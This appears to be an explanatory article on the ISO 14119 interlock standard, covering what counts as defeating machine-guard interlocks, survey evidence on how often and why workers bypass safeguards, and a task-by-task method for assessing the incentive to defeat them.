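# ISO 14119 and the motive to defeat machine interlocks: assessment, design, enforcement and use with AI-directed robots

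## What an interlock is and what the standard requires

ISO 14119 is the international standard for designing and choosing interlocks on machine guards. A guard is a physical barrier, such as a door or a fence panel, that keeps people away from a machine's blades, rollers or tools. An interlock is a device that stops the machine when someone opens the guard and prevents it from running until the guard is closed again. ISO 14119 is part of a series of standards titled *Safety of machinery*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 1998 and the third, which is current, in September 2024. The standard is mainly for machine designers and the committees that write standards for particular kinds of machine. Where a machine-specific standard exists, its requirements take precedence over ISO 14119.

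Much of the standard concerns hardware, such as where to mount a switch, how much force a lock must withstand and which faults a circuit has to detect. One clause concerns defeat, the standard's word for bypassing an interlock so that the machine will run with the door open. Operators and fitters sometimes do this by taping a switch down or pushing a spare actuator into it, because interlocks get in the way of some jobs. A designer who follows the standard has to consider whether anyone would have a reason to defeat the interlock, and look for ways to remove that reason before relying on switches that are hard to defeat.

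### The parts of an interlock on one door

When a lathe sits behind a sliding door, the door is the guard. A shaped metal tongue on the door's leading edge is the actuator, which the switch uses to detect whether the door is closed. The switch is mounted opposite, on the machine frame. When the door closes, the tongue enters the switch and moves a mechanism that closes a set of electrical contacts. According to Görnemann (2016), in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*, a white paper from the sensor maker SICK, an interlocking device consists of at least an actuator and a position switch.

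DGUV's *Auswahl und Anbringung von Verriegelungseinrichtungen* (2014), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, describes how the signal gets from the switch contacts to the motor. The switch sends its signal to a safety relay or safety controller, which operates a contactor, a heavy-duty switch in the motor's power supply. When the operator slides the door open, the tongue leaves the switch, the contacts separate, the contactor opens and the motor loses power. Closing the door again allows a restart, but the operator normally still has to press start.

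On a switch like this, the door's movement must force the contacts apart through rigid parts, without depending on a spring, so that the circuit breaks even if the contacts have welded together. In the simplest circuit that DGUV describes, one switch operates one contactor, nothing checks for faults, and the control system would not reveal that the guard was missing. In the next one up, a controller compares two switches, one with contacts that open as the door moves and one with contacts that close, and stops the machine if their signals conflict. The second switch is mainly there to catch component failures, but anyone who wants to defeat the interlock must also imitate two signals instead of one.

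With a plain interlock, a person can open the door at any moment, which is safe only if the lathe stops before a hand can reach the chuck. For this arrangement, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), the second edition of the standard, requires the access time to be longer than the stopping time, with both counted from the stop command. If the spindle runs on for five seconds after the power goes off and a person can reach it in one second, a plain interlock is not enough. Moving the door farther from the spindle would help, but few workshops have the room. The designer then adds guard locking, a bolt or an electromagnet that holds the door shut until the hazard has ended.

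Guard locking comes in two forms. With unconditional unlocking, the operator can request access at any time; the request stops the machine, and the lock takes longer to release than the machine takes to stop. With conditional unlocking, the lock will not release until the dangerous movement has ended. In a power cut, an electromagnet that needs power to hold the door releases it at once, while a sprung bolt that needs power to release keeps it locked. Designers more often choose the sprung bolt for machines that keep moving under their own inertia, according to *Il defeating di un dispositivo di interblocco associato ai ripari* (Di Donato, Tomassini and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the Italian workers' insurance institute Inail. If a person can walk into the guarded space, the lock may also need an escape release that works from inside without tools.

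Guard locking makes the operator wait every time before opening the door. DGUV lists saving time and avoiding interruptions among the reasons people defeat interlocks, so a lock fitted for safety can also give the lathe's operator a motive to defeat it.

### The five types

The current edition of the standard (ISO, 2024) recognises five types of interlock, sorted mainly by whether the actuator touches the switch and whether it is coded, meaning made to operate a particular switch. A Type 1 device works by contact with an uncoded part, such as a cam on the door or the door's hinge. Type 2 works by contact with a coded actuator, and the lathe's tongue is the usual example. Type 3 detects an uncoded object without contact, as a proximity switch detects nearby metal. Type 4 also works without contact but responds to a coded actuator, such as an RFID tag. Type 5 is the trapped-key device, which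 holds or releases a key as part of a larger system. For example, switching off the power may free the only key that opens the door.

Until 2024 there were only four types, with trapped keys under Type 2. The type numbers are not a ranking, but the types do differ in how easily a person can imitate a closed door. Some Type 3 sensors respond to any suitable object, and DGUV warns that they are so easy to defeat that the installer must always conceal them or put them out of reach.

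Coded actuators make an interlock harder to defeat, but not always by much. ISO calls coding low if the actuator comes in 1 to 9 variations, medium from 10 to 1,000 and high above that. Standard tongues of the same model all carry the same code, so a switch that can't be defeated with a screwdriver or a bit of wire can still be defeated with a spare tongue from the stores. Di Donato and colleagues include a photograph of a kit of actuators of the kind people often use to defeat switches with low coding. An individually coded RFID tag, by contrast, is close to unique. In 2024 ISO added a requirement at all three levels that the interlocking device evaluate the different codes, so a switch that accepts every tag presumably no longer counts as highly coded, however many codes the tags carry.

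### What counts as defeat

The 2024 definition of defeat covers a "reasonably foreseeable action, either manually or by using readily available objects", that makes an interlocking device inoperative or bypasses it. The action counts as defeat only if, as a result, someone uses the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the protective measures it needs.

Three notes explain what ISO means. They cover removing a switch or an actuator with tools that are needed for the machine's normal use or are easy to get (screwdrivers, wrenches, hexagon keys, pliers). Possible substitutes for the real actuator include screws, needles and pieces of sheet metal, and everyday things such as keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. The last note adds spare actuators of every type, along with spare and master keys for trapped-key systems if nobody controls who has them. Spare tongues kept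 in a maintenance department's drawer therefore count as readily available objects.

The second edition, published in 2013, defined defeat as any action that disables or bypasses an interlock, and separately defined defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" as defeat by hand or with readily available objects. The third edition merges the two definitions. Taking an angle grinder to a switch met only the first of the 2013 definitions, and under the merged definition it no longer counts as defeat. The practical effect is probably small, because designers using the 2013 edition already had to minimise the foreseeable kind.

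Some actions that a layman would call tampering fall outside the definition. DGUV's guide to the 2013 edition excludes the use of heavy tools such as crowbars and grinders. It also excludes bridging the contacts, which means joining two terminals so that current flows whether or not the door is closed. This second exclusion is hard to apply consistently, because poking a wire into a switch to imitate the tongue falls within the definition, but using the same wire to join two terminals does not. For switches that connect by a plug, the guide also recommends a pin layout that does not make it obvious how to bridge the contacts with a wire, which suggests that DGUV expects some people to try.

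Changes to control software are a larger gap in the definition. Di Donato and colleagues divide defeat into tampering inside the device, such as changing its operating software; manipulation on the device, such as applying tape, which an inspector can easily see; and evasion, where the person reaches the danger zone without opening the guard. These categories are theirs, not ISO's. The objects in ISO's notes are all physical ones that someone holds against a switch or uses to unscrew it. The definition is most naturally read as not covering an engineer who edits the safety program so that it ignores the door, although one could argue that a laptop with the right programming tool is readily available to a maintenance engineer.

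Software is still partly regulated. ISO 14119 covers the interlocking device but leaves the processing of its signal to other standards, chiefly ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems. ISO 13849-1 has a separate subclause headed "Minimize motivation to defeat safety functions". A safety function is the whole chain from door to motor, so that heading covers more than a definition built around the switch. ISO 14119 also excludes light curtains and other safeguards without a guard. A separate DGUV paper on manipulation starts with a much broader idea, any bypassing or disabling of safeguards, then narrows it to the deliberate and simple kind that a manufacturer can foresee.

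Working with the door open is not always defeat. Di Donato and colleagues point out that a machine may run with a safety function suspended if its designer provided for that and substituted another form of control, such as a button the operator must hold down while the machine makes limited movements. Because the definition depends on what the designer intended, a designer can plan for some acts that would otherwise count as defeat and so make them permitted work.

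### How the provision developed

The idea that defeat is partly the designer's fault entered the standard in 2007. In that year ISO replaced a single subclause of the 1998 edition with a new text on minimising the possibilities of defeat. The introduction to the amendment, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), cites research, without naming it, that operators often try to defeat interlocks, and holds the possibility of defeat to be "primarily attributable to shortcomings in the design of the machine". (German surveys of the problem come in the next section.)

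Under the 2007 text, designers did not have to harden the switch if they dealt with defeat by other means. They could build the protection into the wider system, such as through periodic tests, or remove the foreseeable reason for defeat, which could include adding special operating modes that let people do every foreseeable task safely and efficiently. A note added that this second approach can prevent any defeat of the safety function, a stronger endorsement than any hardening measure received. But ISO placed the design of such functions outside the standard's scope and referred readers to other standards. The detailed instructions were all about switches, and covered coding, concealment and screws that are hard to undo.

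The wording of the 2007 text was also uneven. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The text stated that a designer who relied on the switch itself "should" provide measures against defeat, in proportion to the likelihood of an attempt and the risk that would follow. A few lines later, it stated flatly that interlocking devices "shall" be designed, or come with instructions, so that nobody can defeat them in a reasonably foreseeable manner.

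DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) gave designers a way to estimate how likely defeat was, by rating the incentive to defeat each safeguard. Görnemann reports that Annex H of the second edition of ISO 14119, published in October 2013, contained this method. The requirements moved into a new clause 7, "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices". Removing the reason for defeat, previously an exemption that a designer could claim, became a step in deciding whether further measures were necessary. Di Donato and colleagues regard the clause's first instruction as the most evident novelty. It requires designers to minimize the interlock's interference with operation and the other phases of the machine's life, so that there is as little incentive to defeat it as possible.

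The clause's title changed next. The preparatory draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which went out for voting in January 2021, already had the heading "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocking devices". In the published third edition, this is clause 8, headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". The guidance on assessing motivation is now Annex G.

The content probably shifted less than the title. The contents list in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) divides clause 8 into four parts: system design, the procedure, additional measures to minimise the possibility of defeat, and more such measures for trapped keys. Going by the page numbers, the first two take up about two pages and the additional measures about five. Annex G adds four pages on motivation, but only as guidance, and the foreword's list of main changes does not mention motivation. Fortress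 Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an article from a company that makes interlocks, argues that the committee worked hard on the table of additional measures but still paid too little attention to why an operator would want to defeat an interlock. This complaint is a little more persuasive because Fortress sells the hardware that such measures call for.

The third edition has since also become a European standard, EN ISO 14119:2025. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a German version of an amendment to it, dated September 2026.

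### The decision sequence

The full text of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) costs 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview ends partway through the definitions. The public accounts of the procedure describe the 2013 edition. The heading "Methodology procedure" in the 2024 edition suggests that the sequence has carried over, though details may differ. DGUV reproduces the procedure as a flow chart, and *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from Pilz, another maker of safety components, has an English version. The procedure runs as follows.

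1. The designer applies the basic measures, whatever the incentive. These are the ordinary rules for choosing, mounting and fastening the switch and its actuator. At this stage the designer may use a Type 3 device only if the risk assessment shows that nobody could foreseeably defeat it.
2. The designer asks whether anyone has an incentive to defeat the interlock. If there is none, the procedure ends here.
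3. If there is an incentive, the designer asks whether a change to the machine, or an alternative operating mode, could eliminate or minimise it. Fortress Safety gives modes for setting, tool changing, fault finding, maintenance and process observation as examples. If such a change is possible, the designer makes it.
4. If it is not possible, the designer adds further measures against defeat, such as concealing the switch or fixing the actuator so that nobody can detach it. Which of these apply depends on the type of interlock and its coding, and a later section covers them.

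One basic measure in the first step already addresses the operator's incentive. A strong pull can open an electromagnetic lock without breaking it, so an operator could force the door and restart the machine without having to repair the lock. The 2013 edition therefore requires a delay before the machine can run again, and Görnemann gives ten minutes as one way to meet the requirement. The delay is meant to make forcing the lock take as much time as repairing a broken one.

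On the lathe, the designer might mount the tongue and switch correctly, then learn that the person who sets up each new job needs to watch the tool approach the workpiece and can't see it through a door covered in coolant. This gives the setter an incentive to defeat the interlock. A setting mode would let the lathe turn slowly with the door open while the setter holds down an enabling device. Di Donato and colleagues observe that a restricted mode like this lowers the risk and also weakens the motive to run the machine in automatic mode with the door open. The designer can stop at the third step if the setter can do the whole job in that mode, but if the mode is so slow that it doubles the setting time, the incentive remains.

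The phrase "eliminate or minimize" causes some trouble because a reduced incentive is still an incentive. Fortress Safety writes that additional measures are unnecessary once the designer has eliminated or minimised the motivation, but necessary if a motivation remains foreseeable. Together, the two statements seem to require the designer to check again for a motivation after making the change. Checking again is sensible because a setting mode that looks adequate on paper may be useless for the actual job. DGUV is stricter. Its guide tells designers to reduce the incentive as far as they can, and also to select and mount interlocks so that nobody can defeat them by hand or with a readily available object. A designer who relies on the setting mode alone would satisfy Fortress's account but possibly not DGUV's.

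The 2013 edition makes the sequence a requirement. Görnemann writes that the user of the standard "shall" evaluate the strength of the motivation. Annex H, which shows how to do so, was informative, as is its successor, Annex G. Informative annexes are guidance, so a designer may use a different method as long as the assessment takes place. Other annexes in the 2024 edition, including the one on trapped keys, are normative and carry the same weight as the clauses. The scope statement has also become softer, from "provides measures" to minimise defeat in 2013 to "provides guidance on measures" in 2024, but this does not by itself turn a "shall" in clause 8 into advice. The standard as a whole is voluntary, so a manufacturer may protect people by other means. In the EU, however, following it can bring a presumption of conformity, a legal advantage explained in the section on enforcement.

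## How often safeguards are defeated, and for which tasks

At the second step of the decision sequence, the designer has to judge whether anyone has an incentive to defeat the interlock. How much this step matters depends on how often people defeat interlocks. Most of the evidence that this is common comes from two German surveys, one published in 2006 and one that ran from 2020 to 2022. Their best-known results, 37% and 27%, are averages of what people working in safety believed, since nobody inspected a random sample of machines for either survey.

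### Where the 37% comes from

The first survey began because inspectors kept reporting severe accidents on machines with disabled safeguards, but nobody could count them because the German insurers' accident statistics had no code for defeat. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, ruled out a full census because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies, and used two questionnaires instead. In 2004 a short one went to inspectors and to people on the insurers' training courses, and 940 came back. About 65% came from inspectors or companies' own safety specialists and the rest from other course participants, so the usual description of "about 1,000 experts" is slightly overstated. Inspectors completed the longer questionnaire about a particular machine when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when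 someone at the company pointed one out, which produced 202 cases.

The 37% refers to safeguards, not machines. Respondents to the questionnaire, which Apfeld and colleagues reprint in an annex, estimated what percentage of the safeguards on machines were permanently defeated, and then what percentage were temporarily defeated. The average answers were 14.11% and 22.72%, which add up to 36.83%. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020), a later doctoral thesis from Polytechnique Montréal, correctly applies the figure to protective devices. A later press notice on DGUV's website wrongly applies it to machines, "at least 37%" of all stationary industrial ones.

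The share of safeguards defeated can differ widely from the share of machines with a defeated safeguard, because one machine may have a door, a fence and a light curtain. If every machine had three safeguards and defeats were random, a 37% defeat rate for safeguards would leave about 75% of machines with at least one defeated. Real defeats probably cluster on the most awkward machines, which would lower that share, but nobody has measured by how much.

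Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 15 percentage points for permanent defeat and 20 for temporary. Inspectors put the total at 38% and company safety specialists at 32%. Inspectors see many companies but may remember the bad ones best, while a company specialist knows one plant well and has some reason to think well of it. With 940 replies, another group recruited the same way would probably give much the same averages, but a large sample doesn't correct a bias that most respondents share. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2015) describes the result as a valid estimate of how common defeat is in metalworking, which is true only if the respondents' impressions were accurate.

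### What people were doing at the machine

The short questionnaire also asked which three kinds of work most often lead to defeat. Of those who answered, 45% chose clearing faults on the machine, 40% chose setting, and 35% chose clearing faults in the workflow. Only 15% chose automatic operation.

In the 202 actual cases, setting was still at the top, with 101 machines, but automatic operation was almost level with it, at 100. Apfeld and colleagues explain this partly by noting that people usually clear faults while the machine is in automatic mode, so fault clearing and automatic operation overlap. Another explanation is that in 69% of cases, a safeguard defeated for a particular task was still defeated when the machine went back to automatic operation. A setter who disables a lathe's door switch for one job may therefore leave the next shift with a lathe that runs with its door open.

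Of the 100 machines whose safeguards were defeated in automatic operation, 60 had no safe provision for the manual work involved. For other operating modes, the figure was 63 out of 82. The report's overview puts the share at only 30 to 40%, apparently because it subtracts column totals instead of matching the answers machine by machine. The machine-by-machine figures support the claim in ISO's 2007 amendment that defeat mainly results from poor machine design.

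The other 40 machines did have a safe provision, but people still defeated their safeguards. On the lathes and milling machines in this group, the usual complaint was that the safeguard slowed the work. Apfeld and colleagues describe lathe operators who polish a part with emery cloth or bring the tool up until it just scratches the workpiece. The spindle speeds available in setting mode were too low for this, so they did it in automatic mode with the interlock defeated.

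When asked why people defeat safeguards, respondents to the short questionnaire gave 1,605 reasons. Saving time, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43%, and convenience another 15%. Ignorance or underestimation of the danger accounted for only 11%. On the 202 machines, however, the biggest nuisance was an obstructed view of the work, which averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). Slowing the work averaged 2.01. These problems may need different remedies, since a faster lock release won't help someone who can't see the tool. The engineers on the project were sceptical about some complaints about the view, because coolant and flying chips obscure it on a machining centre even with the door open.

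Sixty-eight of the questionnaires included an estimate of how much longer it takes to clear a fault with the safeguard working. The average was 59%, though a few very high answers, up to 600%, raise the average.

Most of the defeats were easy. They took about 12 minutes on average, and 90% could be undone quickly. Of the 126 descriptions of how people defeated a safeguard, 92 involved an electromechanical switch. In 40 of these, someone had unscrewed the tongue from the door and pushed it into the switch; another 23 involved some other object and only 8 a spare tongue. Switch makers nevertheless admitted privately to the team that they sold far more tongues than switches. Only four descriptions involved changed software, but this is probably too low, because an inspector can't see an edited program the way they can see a tongue sticking out of a switch.

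These were not mainly old machines either. Of those whose year of construction the team knew, 58% were built in 1995 or later. Of the 151 with information about their markings, 109 carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law.

Operators seemed much less worried than inspectors. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger created by the defeat at 4.23 on average, and operators rated it at 2.53. However, an inspector answered the operator's section in 96 of the 202 cases, and the operator was involved in only 22 of those. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what inspectors supposed operators thought, although the answers did not differ significantly when company staff took part.

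### The survey of 2020 to 2022

DGUV's research institute, the IFA, repeated the exercise with an online questionnaire that was open to every sector and took less than five minutes. The institute advertised it at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media, and 839 people responded. Almost 70% were safety professionals, and more than half worked in or for companies with at least 250 employees.

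According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, respondents estimated on average that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% only for certain tasks. Permanent defeat also endangers people who don't know that the safeguard is disabled.

Respondents again named fault clearance most often (63.3%), while 52.1% named setting and 51.1% named repair. All three tasks usually require someone to watch the machine move or to move it precisely. The agreement with 2006 about tasks deserves more weight than either estimate of how common defeat is, because a respondent who exaggerates how common it is may still know which tasks cause it.

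Of those surveyed, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, the kind that normally have interlocks, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls. DGUV suggests that the figure for the last group is lower because these devices get in the way less. That is plausible, but respondents may also see more doors than light curtains, and the question did not correct for the number of each.

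Manufacturers' staff sometimes defeat safeguards themselves or show customers how to do it. In the survey, 21.3% of respondents had known a manufacturer's employees to defeat a safeguard at a company where the respondent worked, most often during installation, test running or commissioning. Some said that the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with substitute actuators. In the 2006 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to defeat the safeguard in 19 of 202, and in 10 the machine had come with the means to do it, such as a key or a code.

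### Whether defeat has become less common

Put side by side, 37% and 27% look like a substantial improvement over some 16 years. The two surveys measured different things, however.

| | 2006 report | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | safeguards | machines |
| Sectors | metalworking | all |
| Recruitment | training courses and inspectorates | trade fairs, seminars, trade press and social media |
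| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| Total for wood and metalworking only | not separately estimated | 39.6% |

The change of sectors could account for the whole drop. In the later survey, respondents from wood and metalworking put the total at 39.6%, compared with 22.4% in raw materials and chemicals and 23.6% in the sector that covers energy, textiles, electrical goods and media. The wood and metalworking figure is the closest equivalent to the 2006 figure and is slightly higher, though the insurer for that sector now covers woodworking too.

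Without a survey that asks the same question of a comparable group, we can't tell whether defeat in metalworking has increased or decreased. If machines usually have several safeguards, 39.6% of machines could correspond to well under 37% of safeguards, which would be an improvement. But the company safety specialists of 2006, who most resemble the later respondents, estimated only 32%.

Respondents' own impressions were more hopeful. Of those surveyed, 57.3% thought that defeat had declined over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought that it had increased. These answers are some evidence of a decline, but they rely on memory, and many respondents had spent the decade trying to reduce defeat. In an early summary, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, the survey's author, Otto (2022), describes the frequency as still considerable and does not claim that it has fallen.

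Self-selection could bias the estimates in either direction. People who answer a questionnaire about defeat may well have seen a lot of it, which would raise the average. Large companies, where estimates were lower, made up more than half of the sample, which would lower the average if smaller companies own most of the machines. The surveys show that safety staff encounter defeat regularly and in many companies, but they can't distinguish a true rate of 27% from one of, say, 15%. Measuring the rate would require unannounced visits to randomly chosen companies to check the switches.

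### Supervisors and company size

Of the later respondents, 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard, and 16.9% gave a clear no. DGUV classes the first group's companies as tolerating defeat, at least sometimes, and compares them with the rest.

In companies that tolerated defeat, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. For permanent defeat, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. The share reporting an accident caused by defeat was about double, at 36.8% compared with 17.9%. DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence, and Otto argues that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly safeguards that resist defeat.

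They may be right, but the correlation would look much the same if the influence ran the other way. Where many machines are defeated, a supervisor is more likely to have noticed at least one, even if their attitude has no effect. A third factor could also produce both results. If a company's machines have no usable setting mode, operators will defeat the door interlocks and supervisors with delivery dates to meet will ignore it. The same person also answered all the questions, so anyone with a low opinion of their company would tend to score it badly on every question.

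The wording adds to the difficulty. The printed question is whether a superior was aware of the defeat, so a supervisor who found tape on a switch and ripped it off would seem to count as tolerant. DGUV's "accident rate" is the share of respondents who know of at least one accident, regardless of the number of machines or years. Otto reports that the link is statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out any of the others.

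The answer affects who has to act. If lax supervision causes defeat, employers need to supervise better, and redesigning a door will achieve less than the designer hopes. If supervisors are lax because the machine is unworkable as supplied, the manufacturer needs to fix it. A study that followed companies through a change of management while they kept the same machines would help to separate the two explanations. In 14% of the 2006 cases, respondents said the company expected operators to defeat safeguards, which suggests that some of the pressure comes from the employer.

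Smaller companies did worse on most measures. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees put the share of affected machines at 37.1%, compared with 23.1% in large companies. More of them knew of a manager who was aware of defeat (59.1% against 45%), and fewer said that their company considered the issue when buying machines (34% against 65.2%). DGUV adds that the 18.6% of respondents who did not rule out tolerating defeat all came from small companies. This can't be correct as printed, because small companies supplied only 14% of respondents. The differences by company size may partly reflect the sectors small companies work in, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

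### Accidents, and studies from other countries

In the later survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they had worked for, and another 27.1% knew of a near miss. The 202 machines in the earlier study had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, although Apfeld and colleagues caution that defeated safeguards were not necessarily the cause.

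The 2004 respondents also guessed that defeat caused about a quarter of all machine accidents. Haghighi repeats a calculation that applies this 25% to German accident totals and attributes more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in 2008 to defeat. Those two figures are estimates based on the respondents' guess, not counts from accident records.

Haghighi reviewed 22 publications on machine accidents. The share of accidents involving defeated safeguards varies widely among studies based on accident files. In Quebec, 14 of 106 reports (13%) on accidents with moving machine parts involved removed or defeated safeguards. A French study of 457 accidents with automated machinery found that guards had been present in 45%, and that defeat explained 30% of those, or about 13% of the total. Someone had disabled the protection in 8 of 31 French accidents with industrial robots. British researchers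 who looked only at computer-controlled machine tools found defeated interlocks in 11 of 23 accidents in one database and 15 of 20 in another.

The British share is probably so high because these machines do most of their work behind an interlocked door, so an operator injured by the tool has often had to defeat a safeguard first. None of these shares measures how much more dangerous a machine is when its safeguards are defeated. That would require knowing how many such machines ran without an accident, and accident files cover only machines that had one.

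Outside Germany, most studies of how common defeat is count the companies where it happens. In a 2007 survey of 300 Swiss companies by the accident insurer Suva, 37% of those responding admitted to having disabled protective devices, which matches the German 37% only by coincidence. Suva itself estimated that defeat occurred in half of companies. When its inspectors made surprise visits and asked for reasons, the most common was saving time (22.8%), ahead of unsuitable machines and poor ergonomics (15.4% each), an order much like the German one.

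An American study is harder to reconcile with the German estimates. Researchers observed at least one defeated safeguard in only 19% of 40 metal-fabrication businesses. They may have missed temporary defeats, especially if someone put the interlock's tongue back on the door when they arrived. Some machines may also have had no guard to defeat, since an earlier study of 824 machines in 40 small metalworking businesses in Minnesota found inadequate guarding. Even so, direct observation produced a much lower figure than asking experts did, so 37% may be an overestimate.

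Sources agree more about why safeguards are defeated than about how often. Haghighi compiled 72 incentives to defeat safeguards from the literature and sorted them into ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate. This list became the basis of a tool for assessing machines already in use, which safety practitioners tried on 18 machines in four Quebec companies. A machine's designer can do something about most of the incentives in the first three groups, such as a poor view or a slow restart, while habits and tolerant managers are mainly the employer's responsibility.

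## Assessing the incentive to defeat, task by task

Surveys show that people most often defeat safeguards for setting and fault clearing, but a designer needs to know which tasks on a particular machine will give them a reason to do so. In 2006, Apfeld and colleagues called for a checklist that would let designers find this out before delivery. DGUV's 2011 method, on which the standard's annex draws, is an Excel sheet from its research institute, the IFA. The sheet has a row for each task and columns for the operating modes, two yes/no questions, and the benefits a worker would gain if the safeguard were out of action.

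The IFA also intended the matrix for people buying a machine and for companies already running one. DGUV's *A new app* (2018), a notice about a version for phones and tablets, says the assessment can be done at any time from design onwards. DGUV's *MaSeM* describes the web application that succeeded this version. Users can enter several safeguards for one machine and export a report of the ratings.

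### Listing the tasks and operating modes

The assessor takes one safeguard at a time, because a lathe's front door may obstruct a job that its rear panel does not affect. The next step is to list every task that someone carries out in the area behind that safeguard. Pilz's poster, which has a table based on the standard, lists nine:

- initial operation
- program tests and test runs
- setting and retooling
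- machining
- removing swarf (metal chips) by hand
- changing the workpiece by hand
- finding faults
- random checks
- measuring and fine tuning

The poster's list omits cleaning and maintenance, so anyone who copies it will miss them. *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019), a checklist for companies that buy and run machines, includes both. Otto also tells buyers to specify the smallest and largest workpieces they will handle, which is useful because a part that barely fits behind the closed door gives operators a reason to leave the door open.

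Broad task names can hide the incentive to defeat an interlock. According to Apfeld and colleagues, the lathe operators who scratched and polished workpieces with the interlock defeated needed about 1,000 revolutions per minute or more. Two other jobs done with the door open, taking the sharp edge off a bore and boring out the chuck jaws, needed more than 500. Setting mode allowed only 50. A designer whose assessment has a single row called "setting" might picture someone moving the tool slowly into position and miss the incentive.

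For each task, the assessor then marks the operating modes in which people do it. Pilz's table has five: automatic, setting, test run, process monitoring and service. Next, the assessor answers two yes/no questions, the first being whether the machine's designer permits the task in those modes. DGUV counts work in the wrong mode as defeat even if nobody has tampered with a switch. This mainly concerns process monitoring, a mode with few safeguards that is allowed only under narrow conditions. If a setter uses it for ordinary setting because it is less trouble, the assessor answers "no".

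The other question is whether the task is possible without defeating the safeguard. If the answer to either question is no, that decides the verdict for the task, and the assessor does not need to rate any benefits.

### Rating the benefits

If both answers are "yes", the assessor asks someone who knows how to operate the machine what advantages defeating the safeguard would have for the work. The person answers as if the safeguard were not there. Pilz's table has eleven kinds of benefit:

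- easier or more convenient work
- faster work or higher productivity
- flexibility, for example for larger workpieces
- higher precision
- better visibility
- better audibility
- less physical effort
- less travel
- greater freedom of movement
- better flow of movement
- fewer interruptions

A blank column is for any other benefit. Each benefit gets a 0 for none, a + for minor or a ++ for substantial. A window that is too small would get a + for visibility, and a guard that keeps the machine from reaching its possible cycle time would get a + for speed. DGUV gives both as examples of safeguards that already hinder work when the machine leaves the factory.

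The verdict for each task follows from fixed rules.

| Incentive | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | both answers are "yes" and every benefit is 0 | no action needed |
| Present | both answers are "yes" and at least one benefit is + or ++ | look for improvements |
| High | either answer is "no" | the machine is unsafe and must not carry the CE mark |

A single plus for audibility therefore gives the same result as eleven double pluses. This is deliberate, because DGUV holds that even the most minor benefit indicates an incentive. Otto points out that a machine may run for 20 years or more, and in that time even the smallest obstruction may lead someone to defeat a safeguard. The rule is cautious, but it makes "present" a very broad category. Almost every interlocked door is likely to be at least slightly more convenient without its interlock for anyone who has to open it during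 a task, so "low" will probably go mostly to doors that nobody needs to open. A designer with fifteen tasks marked "present" has to go back to the individual ratings to decide which to deal with first.

*Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012), a column by a Canadian engineer, turns the same eleven benefits into questions and proposes scoring each one numerically. The assessor sets an acceptable score and also looks at the total, since several small benefits may add up to a good reason to defeat the device. The scores would separate a slight nuisance from a serious one better than the IFA's verdicts do. But Tomei doesn't suggest what the acceptable score should be, and a designer can dismiss almost any benefit by setting it high enough.

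The IFA matrix gives a door the highest rating of any of its tasks and does not allow averaging or weighting across tasks. A door that rates "low" for nine tasks and "high" for the tenth is rated "high" overall. DGUV's reason is that someone who defeats a safeguard for one task may not restore it afterwards, and an average could hide that task.

A verdict of "present" means there is an incentive to defeat the safeguard, but according to DGUV, whether anyone acts on it also depends on how much the obstruction bothers the individual and whether the company tolerates defeat. The matrix covers neither. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) quotes the 2013 annex's instruction to designers for a "present" verdict: "check whether improved practice-orientated safeguards are possible". The matrix also leaves out how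 badly a defeat could injure someone, so the designer needs the ordinary risk assessment for that.

### A machining centre in the matrix

Apfeld and colleagues describe a CNC (computer-controlled) machining centre, built in 2001, whose safeguard had been continuously out of action. The machine was intended for automatic high-speed cutting of metal under liquid coolant. A full enclosure with windowed doors on two sides surrounded a working space about 1 metre high, 1.5 metres wide and 2 metres deep. The main dangers were unpredictable movements of the tool and tool changer, flying chips and possibly broken fragments. The machine complied with the European standard for machining centres and had two modes, automatic and setting.

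Its owner used it to rework large one-off moulds. Changes in temperature and humidity could leave a mould up to 0.05 mm out, and reworking brought it to within 0.01 mm. Before cutting began, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand to a zero point inside an undercut, a recess with material on several sides. Someone had left an actuator permanently in the door switch, so the machine could make every movement with the door open.

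The matrix did not exist at the time, but it can be applied to this case. The task is finding the zero point in setting mode, which the designer permits, so the first answer is "yes". In setting mode, however, the spindle could turn at no more than 50 revolutions per minute, and the cutter needed at least 5,000 to survive contact with the metal. Automatic mode allowed the higher speed, but only with the doors closed, and then the operator could not see well enough into the undercut. The task was therefore impossible without defeating the interlock, so the incentive to defeat it is rated "high".

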